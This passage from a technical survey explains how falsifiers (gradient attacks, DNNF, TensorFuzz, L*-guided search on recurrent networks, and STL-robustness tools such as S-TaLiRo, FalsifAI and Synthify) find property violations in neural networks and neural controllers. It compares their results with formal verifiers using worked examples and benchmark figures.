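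Adding up the units can work badly when the outputs use different scales. Suppose brightening one pixel slightly lowers S by 0.2 degrees and raises P by 0.05. The sum falls by 0.15, so a gradient attack brightens the pixel. But P needed to fall by only 0.2, and this step raises it by a quarter of that amount, while S falls by only a fifteenth of the three degrees required. Writing the condition P ≤ 0.1 as 50P ≤ 5 leaves the property unchanged but multiplies the second unit by 50. Brightening the pixel would then raise the sum by 2.3, so the attack would darken it instead. How a tester writes a property can therefore affect whether the search succeeds.

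A unit has zero gradient once the output meets its constraint. If S is −8 and P is 0.3, only the probability affects the gradient, so a step may push the angle back above −5. If that happens, h₁ becomes positive again and the attack has to correct the angle. The whole suffix has zero gradient only when every constraint is met, and by then the search has succeeded.

The gradient can also vanish far from a violation because of the loss the attack uses. Many attacks maximise the cross-entropy loss, which for this suffix is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the value of output 0. The size of its slope is 1/(1 + eˢ), or about 0.04 when s is 3.2. PGD uses only the sign of each slope, so a tiny slope is still useful. But in 32-bit arithmetic, a common way of computing the slope rounds it to exactly zero once s is above about 17. In the left-turn problem, that happens on images where the drone steers more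 than about 12 degrees to the right. An attack that starts there may not move, although a random restart may find a better starting point. Minimising s directly would avoid this problem, but the gradient could still vanish in flat regions of the original network.

### Which properties fit

DNNF only handles properties whose conditions are made of linear inequalities. The inequalities can also relate inputs to each other or to outputs, because DNNF copies the inputs to the end of the network, where the suffix can use them. If a property involves two networks, DNNF merges them first.

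Shriver and colleagues checked 17 sets of properties from earlier work and found that the method fully covered all but one, a cruise-control benchmark whose property concerned behaviour over time. The program itself accepted only boxes, or unions of boxes, as sets of allowed inputs, so it could handle 13 of the 17 sets and parts of two others.

The number of search problems depends on how a property combines its conditions. If all ten outputs of a network must stay within their own ranges, a counterexample has at least one output that is too low or too high, which gives 20 problems with one constraint each. If only one or more of the ten must stay within range, a counterexample has all ten outside. Each can be too low or too high, so DNNF has to attack 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations separately.

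### Six falsifiers against the verifiers of 2021

Shriver and colleagues combined the reduction with five attacks. They restarted PGD from random points until it found a violation or ran out of time. The other four attacks started from a fixed point and ran once on each problem. They were the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM); its many-step version, the basic iterative method (BIM); DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and moves towards the nearest class boundary; and L-BFGS, a general optimisation method. The sixth falsifier, TensorFuzz, is a fuzzer, which generates test inputs largely at random.

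The four main verifiers were Reluplex, Neurify, Planet and ERAN. Each run had an hour, eight processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory. The table gives the number of problems on which at least one tool of each kind found a violation.

| Networks | Inputs | Problems | Falsifiers | Verifiers | Best single falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE (driving) | 30,000 | 100 | 82 | 33 | BIM, 74 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 20 | 20 | 17 | BIM, PGD and TensorFuzz, 20 each |
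| DroNet (drone) | 40,000 | 10 | 10 | 0 | BIM and PGD, 10 each |

On the 37 ACAS Xu problems not already known to be safe, the falsifiers found three violations that the verifiers missed. The ACAS Xu networks are small enough for verifiers to work quickly, and Neurify often found violations faster than the falsifiers did. A fifth set, of 291 problems, compared two image classifiers, one with 62,464 units and the other with more than 588,000. No verifier in the study could run on this set. PGD found the most violations, but BIM, DeepFool and TensorFuzz each found at least one that no other tool did.

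The DAVE problems tested two networks that steer a car from camera images against the same 50 properties. Each property limited the network's output for all images close to a given one. On the smaller network, with 10,277 units, Neurify found 33 violations and ran out of time on the other 17 properties. Four of the falsifiers each found more than 33 and were almost ten times as fast. On the larger network, with 82,669 units, Neurify ran out of memory before finding any violations. The falsifiers found 82 violations across both networks, and at least 32 of these must be on the larger one because each network had only 50 properties.

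The gap between falsifiers and verifiers partly reflects which verifiers were tested. Neurify found all 33 of the violations that verifiers found on DAVE. Reluplex could not handle the networks' convolutional layers, and Planet reached the time limit on every problem. ERAN, as the study used it, could prove a property but not find a counterexample. The number of falsifiers matters less, because BIM alone found more than twice as many violations as Neurify.

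DroNet exposed a different kind of limit, because the four verifiers could not process its residual connections, which carry values past some layers and add them back in later. The attacks only needed to run the network and compute its gradients, which standard software does for almost any architecture. The result of 10 against 0 shows that the falsifiers worked on a wider range of networks, but it doesn't show how search compares with proof on a network that both can handle.

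The median time to find a violation was 16 seconds across all benchmarks and falsifiers, including the time to rewrite the property. On DAVE, the median rose only from 20.2 to 20.7 seconds with a network eight times larger. These medians leave out failed searches, which were more common on the larger network. Only three of the six falsifiers found any violations there, and DeepFool's count fell from 44 to zero. Shriver and colleagues suspect that DeepFool's default settings were unsuitable.

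### Why TensorFuzz did well on five inputs and failed on 30,000

TensorFuzz was the best falsifier on ACAS Xu but found none of the violations on DAVE. It randomly changes earlier inputs and keeps the results that produce new patterns of activity inside the network. It checks each result against the property but does not use the property to guide the search, so it is a rough substitute for the random baseline missing from the FFN study.

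Shriver and colleagues suggest that TensorFuzz failed because random changes can't cover such a large input space. Random changes mostly cancel out, as in the earlier example with 784 pixels, and they do so more as the number of inputs grows. Suppose all inputs may move equally far and affect the score equally. With five inputs, about one random draw in 40 achieves at least half of the largest possible effect in the right direction. With 30,000 inputs, a draw would have to be 150 standard deviations from the average to do the same, which will never happen in practice.

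A gradient attack moves all 30,000 inputs in a helpful direction at once. FGSM takes only one such step, yet it found 69 of the DAVE violations, while TensorFuzz found none. This difference is much stronger evidence for directed search than anything in the ACAS Xu results.

Random testing can still succeed on networks with many inputs. TensorFuzz found violations of all 20 properties on the MNIST networks, which have 784 inputs. Each property applies to every possible image and requires the scores for two chosen digits to be closer to each other than either is to the score for a third. If the three scores were in no particular order, the chosen two would be the closest pair only a third of the time, so about two thirds of images would violate the property.

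### What has changed since 2021

Some of the verifiers' limits were already disappearing when DNNF came out. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) describes a companion tool that translates networks and properties into the formats that different verifiers accept. With it, Planet and ERAN could run on a benchmark that included a residual network, although neither had been able to process DroNet. Part of the problem was therefore how the verifiers handled particular files and layers, which better software can fix.

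The second international verification competition, held that summer, included 72 problems on two residual networks. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) report in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* that four verifiers each proved between 39 and 58 of them. By 2026, the competition also had properties that involve several networks. Several verifiers had also settled every ACAS Xu problem by then, including all 47 with violations. DroNet was not a benchmark in either year.

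DNNF entered the 2021 competition with its own version of PGD and found 55 violations, while the best verifiers found 177. On ACAS Xu it found 41 of the 47 violations, and an entry called "randgen", apparently a simple random tester, found 28. Directing the search thus added 13 violations, but random testing alone found more than half of the 47.

The difference was much larger on marabou-cifar10, a set of image classifiers, where DNNF found two violations and ERAN found 52. ERAN's entry could also run a PGD attack before attempting a proof, so PGD itself was probably not too weak for these problems. DNNF's settings or implementation may have been at fault, but Bak and colleagues do not give a reason. Either way, a verifier with a good built-in attack could already find more violations than this dedicated falsifier.

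The reduction also proved useful for verifiers. Shriver and colleagues built it into DNNV, along with simplifications of the networks themselves. Of 223 pairs of a verifier and a benchmark that might work together, only 68 worked without DNNV and 166 worked with it. The verifier nnenum, for example, went from one usable benchmark to 13. *Increasing the Applicability of Verification Tools for Neural Networks* (Shriver, 2022) extended the approach to rewriting models of a network's environment.

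DNNF has also been used to help test systems other than neural networks. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a method that trains a network to imitate a physical system and then uses DNNF to look for an input that takes the imitation into a forbidden state.

In 2026, Shriver entered the verification competition with an early version of Agate, a new tool that uses a similar reduction. Agate puts all the alternatives into a single network, so it does not need a separate search for each one. It runs a simple attack and, at the same time, a branch-and-bound verifier based on interval arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues list 254 correct proofs for Agate, but also 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Each of those answers carried a 150-point penalty, and Agate finished last with a score of zero.

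In his description of the tool, Shriver attributes part of this result to a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples, which he has since fixed. The ACAS Xu results fit that explanation. The organisers penalised 46 of Agate's answers on that benchmark, which has 47 violations, so Agate may have found nearly all of them and written them out incorrectly. But the organisers also penalised 18 answers on a set of 21 problems about image generators, where other tools had proved that at least eight of the properties hold. At most 13 of the properties could be violated, so at least five of the violations Agate reported were false. The submitted version also could not handle strict inequalities.

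## Recurrent networks: search guided by a learned automaton

FFN and DNNF both search over fixed-size inputs whose values can change by small amounts. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal state after each one, so it can classify sequences of any length. If the symbols are letters, a falsifier has no box to sample and cannot move a letter slightly along a gradient.

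*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider, Roy and colleagues, 2020) instead guides the search with a small automaton that learns to imitate the network. The program searches the automaton for a string that would violate the property, then runs that string on the real network. In the main experiment, the program ran the network a tenth as often as random sampling and found much shorter counterexamples, but slightly fewer of them.

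### Properties of strings

The networks in this case accept or reject strings over a finite alphabet. The property is a deterministic finite automaton A, a machine with a fixed number of states. The automaton always starts in the same state, and each letter moves it to a state that depends only on the current state and the letter. It accepts a string if it ends in a state marked as accepting.

A accepts the strings that the network R is allowed to accept. The property holds when L(R) ⊆ L(A), where L(R) and L(A) are the sets of strings that R and A accept. A counterexample is a string that R accepts and A rejects.

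Khmelnitsky and colleagues use the example of a network meant to recognise valid XML documents. No finite automaton can recognise them all, because tags can be nested to any depth. But an automaton can check that every opening tag has a closing tag of the same name somewhere after it. A document that opens and closes one "author" tag, then opens a second and never closes it, fails this check. A document that opens two "author" tags in a row and then closes only one passes, although it isn't valid XML, so checking this property finds only some of the network's mistakes.

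### Learning an automaton by asking questions

The program builds its automaton with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an unknown set of strings through two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a particular string belongs to the set. An equivalence query asks whether a complete automaton, the hypothesis H, accepts exactly the strings in the set. If it doesn't, the answer must include a string that H classifies incorrectly.

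L* records the answers in a table with a row for each string it has tried and a column for each continuation. Two strings with the same row lead to the same state of H, because no continuation tried so far distinguishes them. When a new string shows that H is wrong, L* adds rows and columns until the strings it had wrongly assigned to the same state have different rows.

In *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026) give a computer-checked proof that L\* stops after finitely many steps if a finite automaton can describe the set and every reported disagreement is genuine. They also prove that the result is correct if, in addition, the answer "H is right" is always true.

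A recurrent network answers a membership query by running on the string. It can't answer an equivalence query, because nobody can compare it with H on infinitely many strings. Khmelnitsky and colleagues replace that query with two checks, which gives the following loop:

1. L* runs the network on enough strings to build a hypothesis H.
2. An exact algorithm runs H and A side by side and looks for a string that H accepts and A rejects.
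3. If there is such a string, the program runs it on the network. If the network accepts it, it is a real counterexample and the search ends. If the network rejects it, the counterexample is spurious, and L* uses it to correct H.
4. If there is no such string, the program draws random strings and looks for one that the network accepts and H rejects. L* uses any such string to correct H. If a full sample contains none, the program reports "property satisfied".

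Random testing in the last step is easier than ordinary random testing because it looks for any disagreement between the network and H. H accepts only allowed strings at that point, so every violation is also a disagreement, and the many disagreements that are not violations still improve H. The program needs to learn which allowed strings the network rejects only if that helps it rule out a violation.

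### A worked example

Suppose a network reads strings of a's and b's and must reject every string with two or more b's, but it has learned to count b's modulo three. It correctly rejects strings with two, five or eight b's, but wrongly accepts strings with three, four or six.

L* first runs the network on the empty string, on a and on b. The network accepts all three, so the first hypothesis has a single state and accepts every string. The shortest forbidden string that this hypothesis accepts is bb. The network rejects bb, so this counterexample is spurious.

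L* adds b and bb to its table and tries them with further letters. These are the rows that matter:

| String | Accepted? | Accepted with another b? |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | yes |
| b | yes | no |
| bb | no | yes |
| bbb | yes | yes |

The row for bbb matches the row for the empty string, so L* treats the two as the same state. Adding an a never changes the row. The new hypothesis therefore has three states in a ring, where each b moves to the next state and each a leaves the state unchanged. The shortest forbidden string it accepts is bbb. The network accepts bbb too, so this counterexample is real. The whole search used 11 different strings.

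In H, the string bbb leads around the ring and back to the starting state, so H accepts any number of repetitions of bbb, all of which violate the property. Running the network on six, nine and twelve b's would confirm that it accepts these strings too. A random tester would also find a violation quickly, because about two thirds of long strings violate this property. But it would probably report a long, jumbled string of both letters, which would do little to show that the network miscounts.

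Khmelnitsky and colleagues found such a family in one of their test networks. The counterexample was abcee, and abce formed a loop in H. They repeated abce between 1 and 100 times before the final e, and the network wrongly accepted all 100 strings.

They then automated this test for every counterexample. The program looks for loops that return both H and A to the same state, which guarantees that A rejects every repetition, so only the network's answers need checking. If the network accepts more than 20 of the 100 repetitions, the program reports a "faulty flow", which it did for 81 of 109 counterexamples. The threshold is lenient, and they did not try inserting random strings instead of loops for comparison, so some of these flows may only reflect a network that accepts too many long strings in general.

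### What "property satisfied" means

Like FFN and DNNF, this program reports only real counterexamples, but its "property satisfied" is not a proof. No method that only runs the network could prove the property without further assumptions. The reason goes back to *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999), which introduced the loop of learning, checking and testing for systems of unknown structure. Such a system may work like a combination lock, in which the fault appears only after one exact sequence of letters. With ten letters and seven states, a tester may have to try nearly all 10⁶ sequences of six letters. The search is sure to end if the tester knows a limit on the number of states, but a recurrent network has no useful limit of this kind.

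Khmelnitsky and colleagues therefore use statistical model checking, which is random testing with a sample large enough to support a stated guarantee. The tester chooses an error ε, a risk γ and a probability distribution over strings. "Property satisfied" means that a string drawn from this distribution has a probability below ε of being a counterexample. With probability at least 1 − γ, the random draws lead to a correct claim.

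By default, the program stops with a fixed probability before each letter and otherwise picks a letter uniformly. If it stops with probability 0.1, the average string has nine letters and only about one in 42,000 has more than 100. A network that handles strings of up to 100 letters correctly but accepts every longer forbidden string could therefore pass with ε = 1/2,000.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of counterexamples in n independent draws differs from the true probability by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to γ gives the sample size n = ln(2/γ)/(2ε²).

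The preprint swaps the two parameters, giving ln(2/ε)/(2γ²). For ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.05, the correct formula requires about 1.84 million strings, while the swapped one requires only 1,520. The conference version, *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, corrects the formula in the algorithm. The journal version, *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022), also corrects it there, but its proof still contains the swapped formula. The mistake did not affect the main experiments because they set both parameters to 1/2,000.

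Hoeffding's formula also requires far more strings than this verdict needs, because it is designed to estimate a share of any size, while the program only has to rule out a share of ε or more after seeing no failures. The simpler bound for random testing, which gave 3/N at 95% confidence, requires only about ln(1/γ)/ε strings. For the experimental settings, that is 15,200 strings, compared with 16.6 million under Hoeffding's formula.

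In the experiments, the property-directed program used a sample size close to the smaller one, (ln(1/γ) + (k + 1) ln 2)/ε, where k is the number of earlier equivalence queries. The sample grows with k because the program may compare the network with many hypotheses, and each comparison is another chance for a wrong hypothesis to pass by luck. The first comparison needs 16,588 strings, and each later one needs 1,386 more than the one before.

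The choice of distribution matters even more for robustness, to which the conference version extends the method. A network is robust around a given string if its classification stays the same for every string within a small number of changes. A string of 100 a's and b's has about 79 million neighbours with up to five changed letters, but the default distribution gives them a combined probability below 10⁻²². Any network would therefore count as robust around that string under the paper's definition. A useful result requires drawing strings from the neighbourhood itself, as the random sampler in the robustness experiments did.

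### Tests against sampling and full extraction

For their main experiment, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random automata with up to 30 states and five letters. They trained a recurrent network to imitate each one and kept only networks with more than 95% accuracy on the training strings. They created properties by turning some of the original automata's rejecting states into accepting ones. Each original automaton always satisfies the properties made from it, so every counterexample is a mistake the network made in learning that automaton.

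They compared three methods on 138 properties, with a limit of ten minutes each. Random sampling draws strings and checks each one against the property. Full extraction uses L* to build an automaton that closely matches the network, and only then checks that automaton against the property.

| Method | Properties with a counterexample | Average length | Average time | Average runs of the network |
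|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 122 | 111 letters | 92 s | 286,063 |
| Full extraction | 30 | 7 letters | 444 s | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed search | 109 | 11 letters | 21 s | 28,318 |

Full extraction did worst because its target was the network's entire behavior, including mistakes unrelated to the property. Its automata had 319 states on average, although the networks had learned from automata with at most 30. The final automata from the property-directed search had 26 states on average.

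The average times probably overstate how much faster the property-directed search is than random sampling. The sampler used Hoeffding's formula, so it could not report "property satisfied" before drawing 16.6 million strings. At its average speed of about 3,100 strings a second, that would take an hour and a half. The 16 searches that found nothing therefore probably ran for the full ten minutes, which would account for about 70 seconds of the sampler's 92-second average. The successful searches would then have taken about 25 seconds on average, close to the 21 seconds of the property-directed search.

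The missed violations also show how weak a "property satisfied" verdict can be. The property-directed search found no counterexample for 29 properties, but random sampling found one for at least 13 of them. If the average of 21 seconds covers all 138 searches, at most four reached the time limit. At least nine of these 13 searches must then have ended with "property satisfied" even though a counterexample existed. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows violations as long as they make up less than one string in 2,000.

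A second experiment used records of who met whom in schools, a hospital and other places. Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained seven networks to recognise chains of contacts along which an infection could spread. The property was that consecutive people in an accepted chain must have met at some point. All three methods found a violation for every network. Full extraction took about 11 minutes. The property-directed search took 0.41 seconds on average and random sampling took 0.48, so directing the search saved almost no time compared with random sampling.

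The property-directed counterexamples each named two people, so each one directly identifies a contact that the network had invented. The counterexamples from random sampling named between two and seven people for six of the networks and 71 for the other. However, the training data came from chains of 5 to 15 people, so the two-person strings were probably unlike any training example.

The journal version also tests different ways of drawing strings when the program compares the network with H. With a five-minute limit, the default distribution led to counterexamples for 94 properties. Using H to draw strings raised this to 109 and cut the average time from 89 to 38 seconds. A third method, which used the network's score to steer towards strings whose classification was uncertain, led to counterexamples for only 30 properties.

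### Black-box checking beyond neural networks

The strongest evidence for checking every hypothesis comes from ordinary software. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues tested the method on 77 models of real network protocols and industrial controllers in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (2026). For 118 violated properties, they could also learn the complete model and check it afterwards. Checking each hypothesis during learning took, on average, 3% as many queries as learning the complete model first. In one system with 3,966 states, hypotheses with an average of 14 states were enough to expose five violations.

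The method saved far fewer queries when there was no violation to find. On systems that satisfied at least one property, it needed on average 92% as many queries as learning the full model, because it had to keep refining H until the end.

Pellen and colleagues also compared black-box checking with a random tester that avoided repeating input sequences. Black-box checking found all 48 bugs and the random tester found 32. The choice of bugs favoured black-box checking, since it only included bugs that this method had already found with low to moderate effort. The random tester needed fewer tests for some bugs, but its tests were longer, and it always needed more input symbols in total.

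One of their additions, a monitor, would also suit recurrent networks. It compares every output with the property as soon as the system produces it, instead of waiting for the next hypothesis. This reduced the queries per bug to 79% on average. In the example with a's and b's, L* had already run bbb while filling in its table, so a monitor would have reported the violation then. The published loop for recurrent networks also passes disagreements from its random sample to L* without checking whether they violate the property.

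These software systems have a finite number of states, 210 on average, so L* can eventually learn them completely. A recurrent network may accept a set of strings that no finite automaton describes, in which case L* may refine H forever. *On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning* describes a related method that learns the set of violating strings directly. If the learned set is not empty, the network certainly violates the property, but an empty set again gives only a limit on the probability of a violation.

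A proof requires looking inside the network. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020), Jacoby, Barrett and Katz search for invariants, which are statements about the internal state that remain true after every step. With a suitable invariant, they can replace the recurrent network with a feed-forward one that an existing verifier can check. Khmelnitsky and colleagues point out that this method proves a property only for sequences up to a chosen length.

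## Neural controllers in a feedback loop

Unlike a recurrent network, a network that steers a car often has no internal memory, but its past decisions still matter because each command changes the position and speed it receives next. Engineers call this a feedback loop and the controlled machine the plant. We can rarely judge a single output in such a loop by itself, since gentle braking, for example, is fine on an empty road but disastrous ten metres behind a lorry. The property therefore has to describe a whole run, as in "the car never comes within 5 metres of the one ahead".

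To test a property like this, a falsifier simulates the plant and the network together. A single test may run the network hundreds of times and solve the plant's equations of motion between commands. Tests therefore take much more computation than in the earlier cases, so the choice of tests matters more.

### Scoring a whole run

Engineers usually write these properties in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time to ordinary conditions. Its main operators are "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until", each with a time interval. The formula □[0,60](altitude > 100), for example, requires an aircraft to stay above 100 metres for the first 60 seconds.

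STL also gives every run a robustness value, which is negative if the run violates the property and otherwise measures how close it came to a violation. This extends the score g(x) from single outputs to whole runs. Comparisons, "and" and "or" work as before, so "and" still takes the smaller of two values. "Always" takes the smallest value over its time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

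For the altitude property, the robustness is the lowest altitude minus 100. Here are two runs, with only four measurements each:

| Run | 0 s | 20 s | 40 s | 60 s | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 m | 150 m | 130 m | 160 m | 130 − 100 = 30 |
| B | 170 m | 120 m | 104 m | 140 m | 104 − 100 = 4 |

Both runs satisfy the property, but run B comes within 4 metres of breaking it. A search would therefore make small changes to run B's conditions, such as the starting speed or the wind. If a change lowers the minimum altitude to 98 metres, the robustness is −2 and the search has found a counterexample.

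The same rules work for more complicated properties. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest for falsifiers. In one problem, a neural network positions a floating magnet. Whenever the magnet is too far from its target, it must get close enough within two seconds and then stay there for one second. Each one-second window gets the score of its worst point. Each moment when the magnet is too far away gets the score of the best window that starts in the next two seconds. The robustness of the run is the score of its worst moment.

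### Lowering the robustness

The input to the magnet system is a target position that changes over 40 seconds. A search cannot handle an arbitrary curve, so one version of the problem limits the target to three constant values in turn, each between 1 and 3. The search space is then a three-dimensional box.

S-TaLiRo, a widely used falsifier, searches such a box by simulated annealing. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how PSY-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, does this. The search simulates a random input and computes the robustness, then changes the input slightly and simulates again. If the robustness falls, the search continues from the new input. If it rises by Δ, the search still continues from the new input with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls over time.

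Suppose the search is at run B and a small change raises the robustness from 4 to 9. At a temperature of 10, the search accepts this worse run with probability e^(−0.5), or 61%. At a temperature of 1, the probability is only 0.7%. Early on, when the temperature is high, the search can therefore leave a region where every small change raises the robustness. Later, it seldom accepts much worse runs. The search needs no gradients and treats the whole system as a black box.

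Robustness is not always a good guide. In the 2026 contest, the team behind ATheNA, an extension of S-TaLiRo, could combine robustness with hints from studying each model. For the magnet, they gave robustness only 20% of the weight and gave the other 80% to a hint to make the target position as low as possible at 20 seconds.

### When one condition hides another

Taking the smaller of two values causes trouble when they have different units. Suppose a drone must stay above 100 metres and keep its bank angle below 0.5 radians. The table shows three runs that satisfy both conditions.

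| Run | Lowest altitude | Largest bank angle | Altitude margin | Angle margin | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 130 m | 0.10 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| D | 101 m | 0.10 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| E | 150 m | 0.12 | 50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Run D came within a metre of the altitude limit, but it scores no better than C, and the search would rank E ahead of both. The angle margin can never exceed 0.5, so the altitude has no effect on the score until the drone is less than half a metre from the limit. Dividing each margin by its limit, 100 metres or 0.5 radians, gives C, D and E scores of 0.3, 0.01 and 0.5, which correctly puts D first. But someone has to choose these divisors, and different ones can change the order.

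Shi and colleagues give an example with a self-driving car. For 200 time steps, its heading must stay within 90° of the road's direction and its distance from the centre line must stay below 2 metres. Each limit applies to both the left and the right, which makes four conditions. In 50 searches, PSY-TaLiRo found violations of only the two heading conditions.

Shi and colleagues explain that a search tends to keep exploiting whichever condition is easiest to violate. The choice of units may also have contributed. For a car driving straight along the centre line, the distance margin is 2, and the heading margin is 90 in degrees or 1.57 in radians. The search would start with the smaller margin, which is the distance if the heading is measured in degrees and the heading if it is measured in radians. The result fits radians, which the paper uses for some of its other systems.

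### Looking for unfamiliar behaviour

A search that only lowers robustness can spend all its time in one region while the violations are in another. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues try to prevent this in *FalsifAI* with coverage, an idea from software testing. A programmer may measure the share of a program's lines that tests have run, because lines that no test has run may contain undetected bugs. For a neural network, the simplest equivalent is the share of units whose output has exceeded a threshold in at least one test.

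In a feedback loop, it also matters how long a unit stays active and how its output changes. FalsifAI therefore offers eight measures of coverage. One requires a unit to exceed the threshold at some instant, and another requires it to stay above the threshold for a minimum time. Others require a large rise or fall in its output within a set interval, or a steady increase or decrease. Two more require the unit to be among the most active ones, either at an instant or for a minimum time.

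Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a sharp bend pushes one unit to 0.9 for a single control step. This covers the unit under the first measure, but not under one that requires two seconds of activity. A long, gentle bend that holds the unit at 0.6 for three seconds would count as new behaviour under the second measure.

None of these measures uses the property, and new behaviour may be safe. FalsifAI therefore combines coverage with robustness, which is computed from the property. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the tool keeps a queue of candidate input signals. It simulates the system on a signal from the queue, computes the robustness and measures the coverage inside the controller. It then generates new signals to lower the robustness, giving priority to those that increased the coverage.

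The evaluation in *FalsifAI* (2023) used more than 12,000 runs, with 18 neural controllers and six properties, on three kinds of system: a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, a fuel controller and a power converter. FalsifAI had a significantly higher success rate than Breach and S-TaLiRo, two falsifiers that use only robustness.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that ignores the inside of the network and favours parts of the input space that it has not yet tried. FalsifAI's guidance from the network's units was better overall, but it did not always beat this version. Some of the improvement over Breach and S-TaLiRo therefore probably comes from spreading out the tests, which any black-box falsifier could do.

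### Searching a cheap copy of the controller

On the self-driving car, PSY-TaLiRo spent 79% of its time running the neural network, 14% simulating the car and 7% on the search itself. Synthify, the tool that Shi and colleagues developed, replaces the network with a much simpler program during the search. For this car, the entire program is one formula:

steering = 0.207 × heading − 0.313 × distance − 0.272

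Synthify finds these coefficients by making many small random changes to them, comparing the resulting commands with those of the network, and shifting the coefficients towards the changes that gave the closest match. It then uses simulated annealing to look for a violation with the formula as the controller. When it finds one, it runs the real network on the same input. If the network also violates the property, Synthify reports a counterexample. Otherwise, it adjusts the coefficients to imitate the network better on that input and continues searching. The loop resembles the search through learned automata, with a linear formula in place of the automaton.

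Synthify also avoids the problem of hidden conditions by working on one condition at a time. It picks a condition at random with probability ε, which Shi and colleagues set to 0.9, and otherwise picks the one that has come closest to a violation so far.

Synthify was compared with PSY-TaLiRo on eight systems, first with 50 searches per system and then with a ten-minute limit. In each table cell, the first number is for PSY-TaLiRo and the second is for Synthify.

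| System | Successful searches | Violations found in 10 minutes | Conditions violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 99.8% / 100% | 100 / 561 | 50% / 99% |
| Pendulum | 0% / 100% | 0 / 24 | 0% / 25% |
| Quadcopter | 99% / 100% | 82 / 177 | 75% / 100% |
| Self-driving car | 96% / 100% | 60 / 151 | 50% / 100% |
| Lane keeping | 0% / 100% | 0 / 159 | 0% / 90% |
| Four-car platoon | 42% / 100% | 6 / 627 | 7% / 76% |
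| Eight-car platoon | 0% / 100% | 0 / 472 | 0% / 81% |
| Oscillator | 99% / 100% | 90 / 471 | 100% / 100% |

The perfect success rate applies only to systems already known to fail. Shi and colleagues started with 15 systems and left out seven that had never violated their properties in earlier experiments. They also did not run PSY-TaLiRo's built-in random search, because earlier studies had found simulated annealing more effective. The table therefore doesn't show how much either tool improves on random testing, and violations were clearly easy to find in four of the systems.

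On the five systems where PSY-TaLiRo succeeded, Synthify took an average of 2.6 seconds per violation and PSY-TaLiRo took 33.2. This 12.8-fold advantage comes mostly from the four-car platoon, where Synthify took 1 second and PSY-TaLiRo took 129. On the other four systems, Synthify was between two and 5.5 times as fast. The times closely match the ten-minute limit divided by the number of violations, so they seem to be averages over a long session. Building the formula takes Synthify about nine seconds, so someone who needs only one counterexample for the pole on a cart might get it sooner from PSY-TaLiRo, which took about six seconds per violation.

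A faster controller can explain only part of the improvement. On the self-driving car, a controller that took no time to run would have made PSY-TaLiRo only 4.7 times as fast. Speed also can't explain why Synthify succeeded more often in the same number of searches. When Shi and colleagues removed the formula but kept the choice of conditions, the success rate fell from 100% to 52%. One possible reason is that the robustness changes more smoothly when a linear formula is in control, which makes it easier for the search to reduce.

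Removing the choice of conditions reduced the variety of violations Synthify found. It still succeeded in every search, but the share of conditions it violated fell from 84% to 46%.

The formulas roughly imitated the network. Their commands differed from the network's by 19% of the output range on average, and by 40% for the oscillator. Even so, Synthify averaged only two false violations per system in 50 searches, and had none for the oscillator. The oscillator's violations may therefore depend more on its starting state than on what the controller does.

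With the formula in place, simulating the plant took up two thirds of Synthify's time. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2026) describes a way to reduce that time. The method uses search techniques from robot motion planning to extend partial simulations of a car with a neural controller, instead of starting each test from the beginning. Synthify is limited to systems with a modest number of inputs, because a camera image, for example, would give the formula thousands of coefficients.

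### Ruling out safe regions first

*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses bounds to decide where a falsifier should search. The controller in the study is ordinary code, but neural networks model the plant and the property.

One of the two test systems is a water tank whose level must not exceed 8 for 30 seconds. The code has four branches that open or close the valves depending on the level. Ten control steps allow 4¹⁰ (about a million) sequences of branches, which an unguided falsifier has to search one by one.

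RampoNN arranges the sequences in a tree. For each branch, it works out the range of commands the code can produce. It then uses bound propagation to calculate a reachable set, which contains every state the tank could be in, and derives an interval for the robustness from that set. If the highest level is certain to lie between 5.5 and 7.2, the robustness lies between 0.8 and 2.5. Every run in that branch is safe, so RampoNN discards the branch. If the highest level lies between 6.5 and 8.3, the robustness lies between −0.3 and 1.5, so RampoNN looks at longer sequences. S-TaLiRo then searches the complete sequences still undecided.

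This only works if the bounds are tight. The robustness formula consists of minimums and maximums, which ReLU units can represent exactly, but the bounds for such networks become very loose over several steps. RampoNN therefore uses networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials. A polynomial in Bernstein form never leaves the range between its smallest and largest coefficients, so it is easy to bound. To compute a minimum, RampoNN uses the identity

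min(a, b) = (a + b − |a − b|) / 2

and replaces the absolute value with a polynomial. On the interval from −1 to 1, the version of degree two is (1 + x²)/2. It is correct at both ends but gives 0.5 instead of 0 in the middle. Higher degrees fit better, and RampoNN widens the robustness interval to allow for the remaining error.

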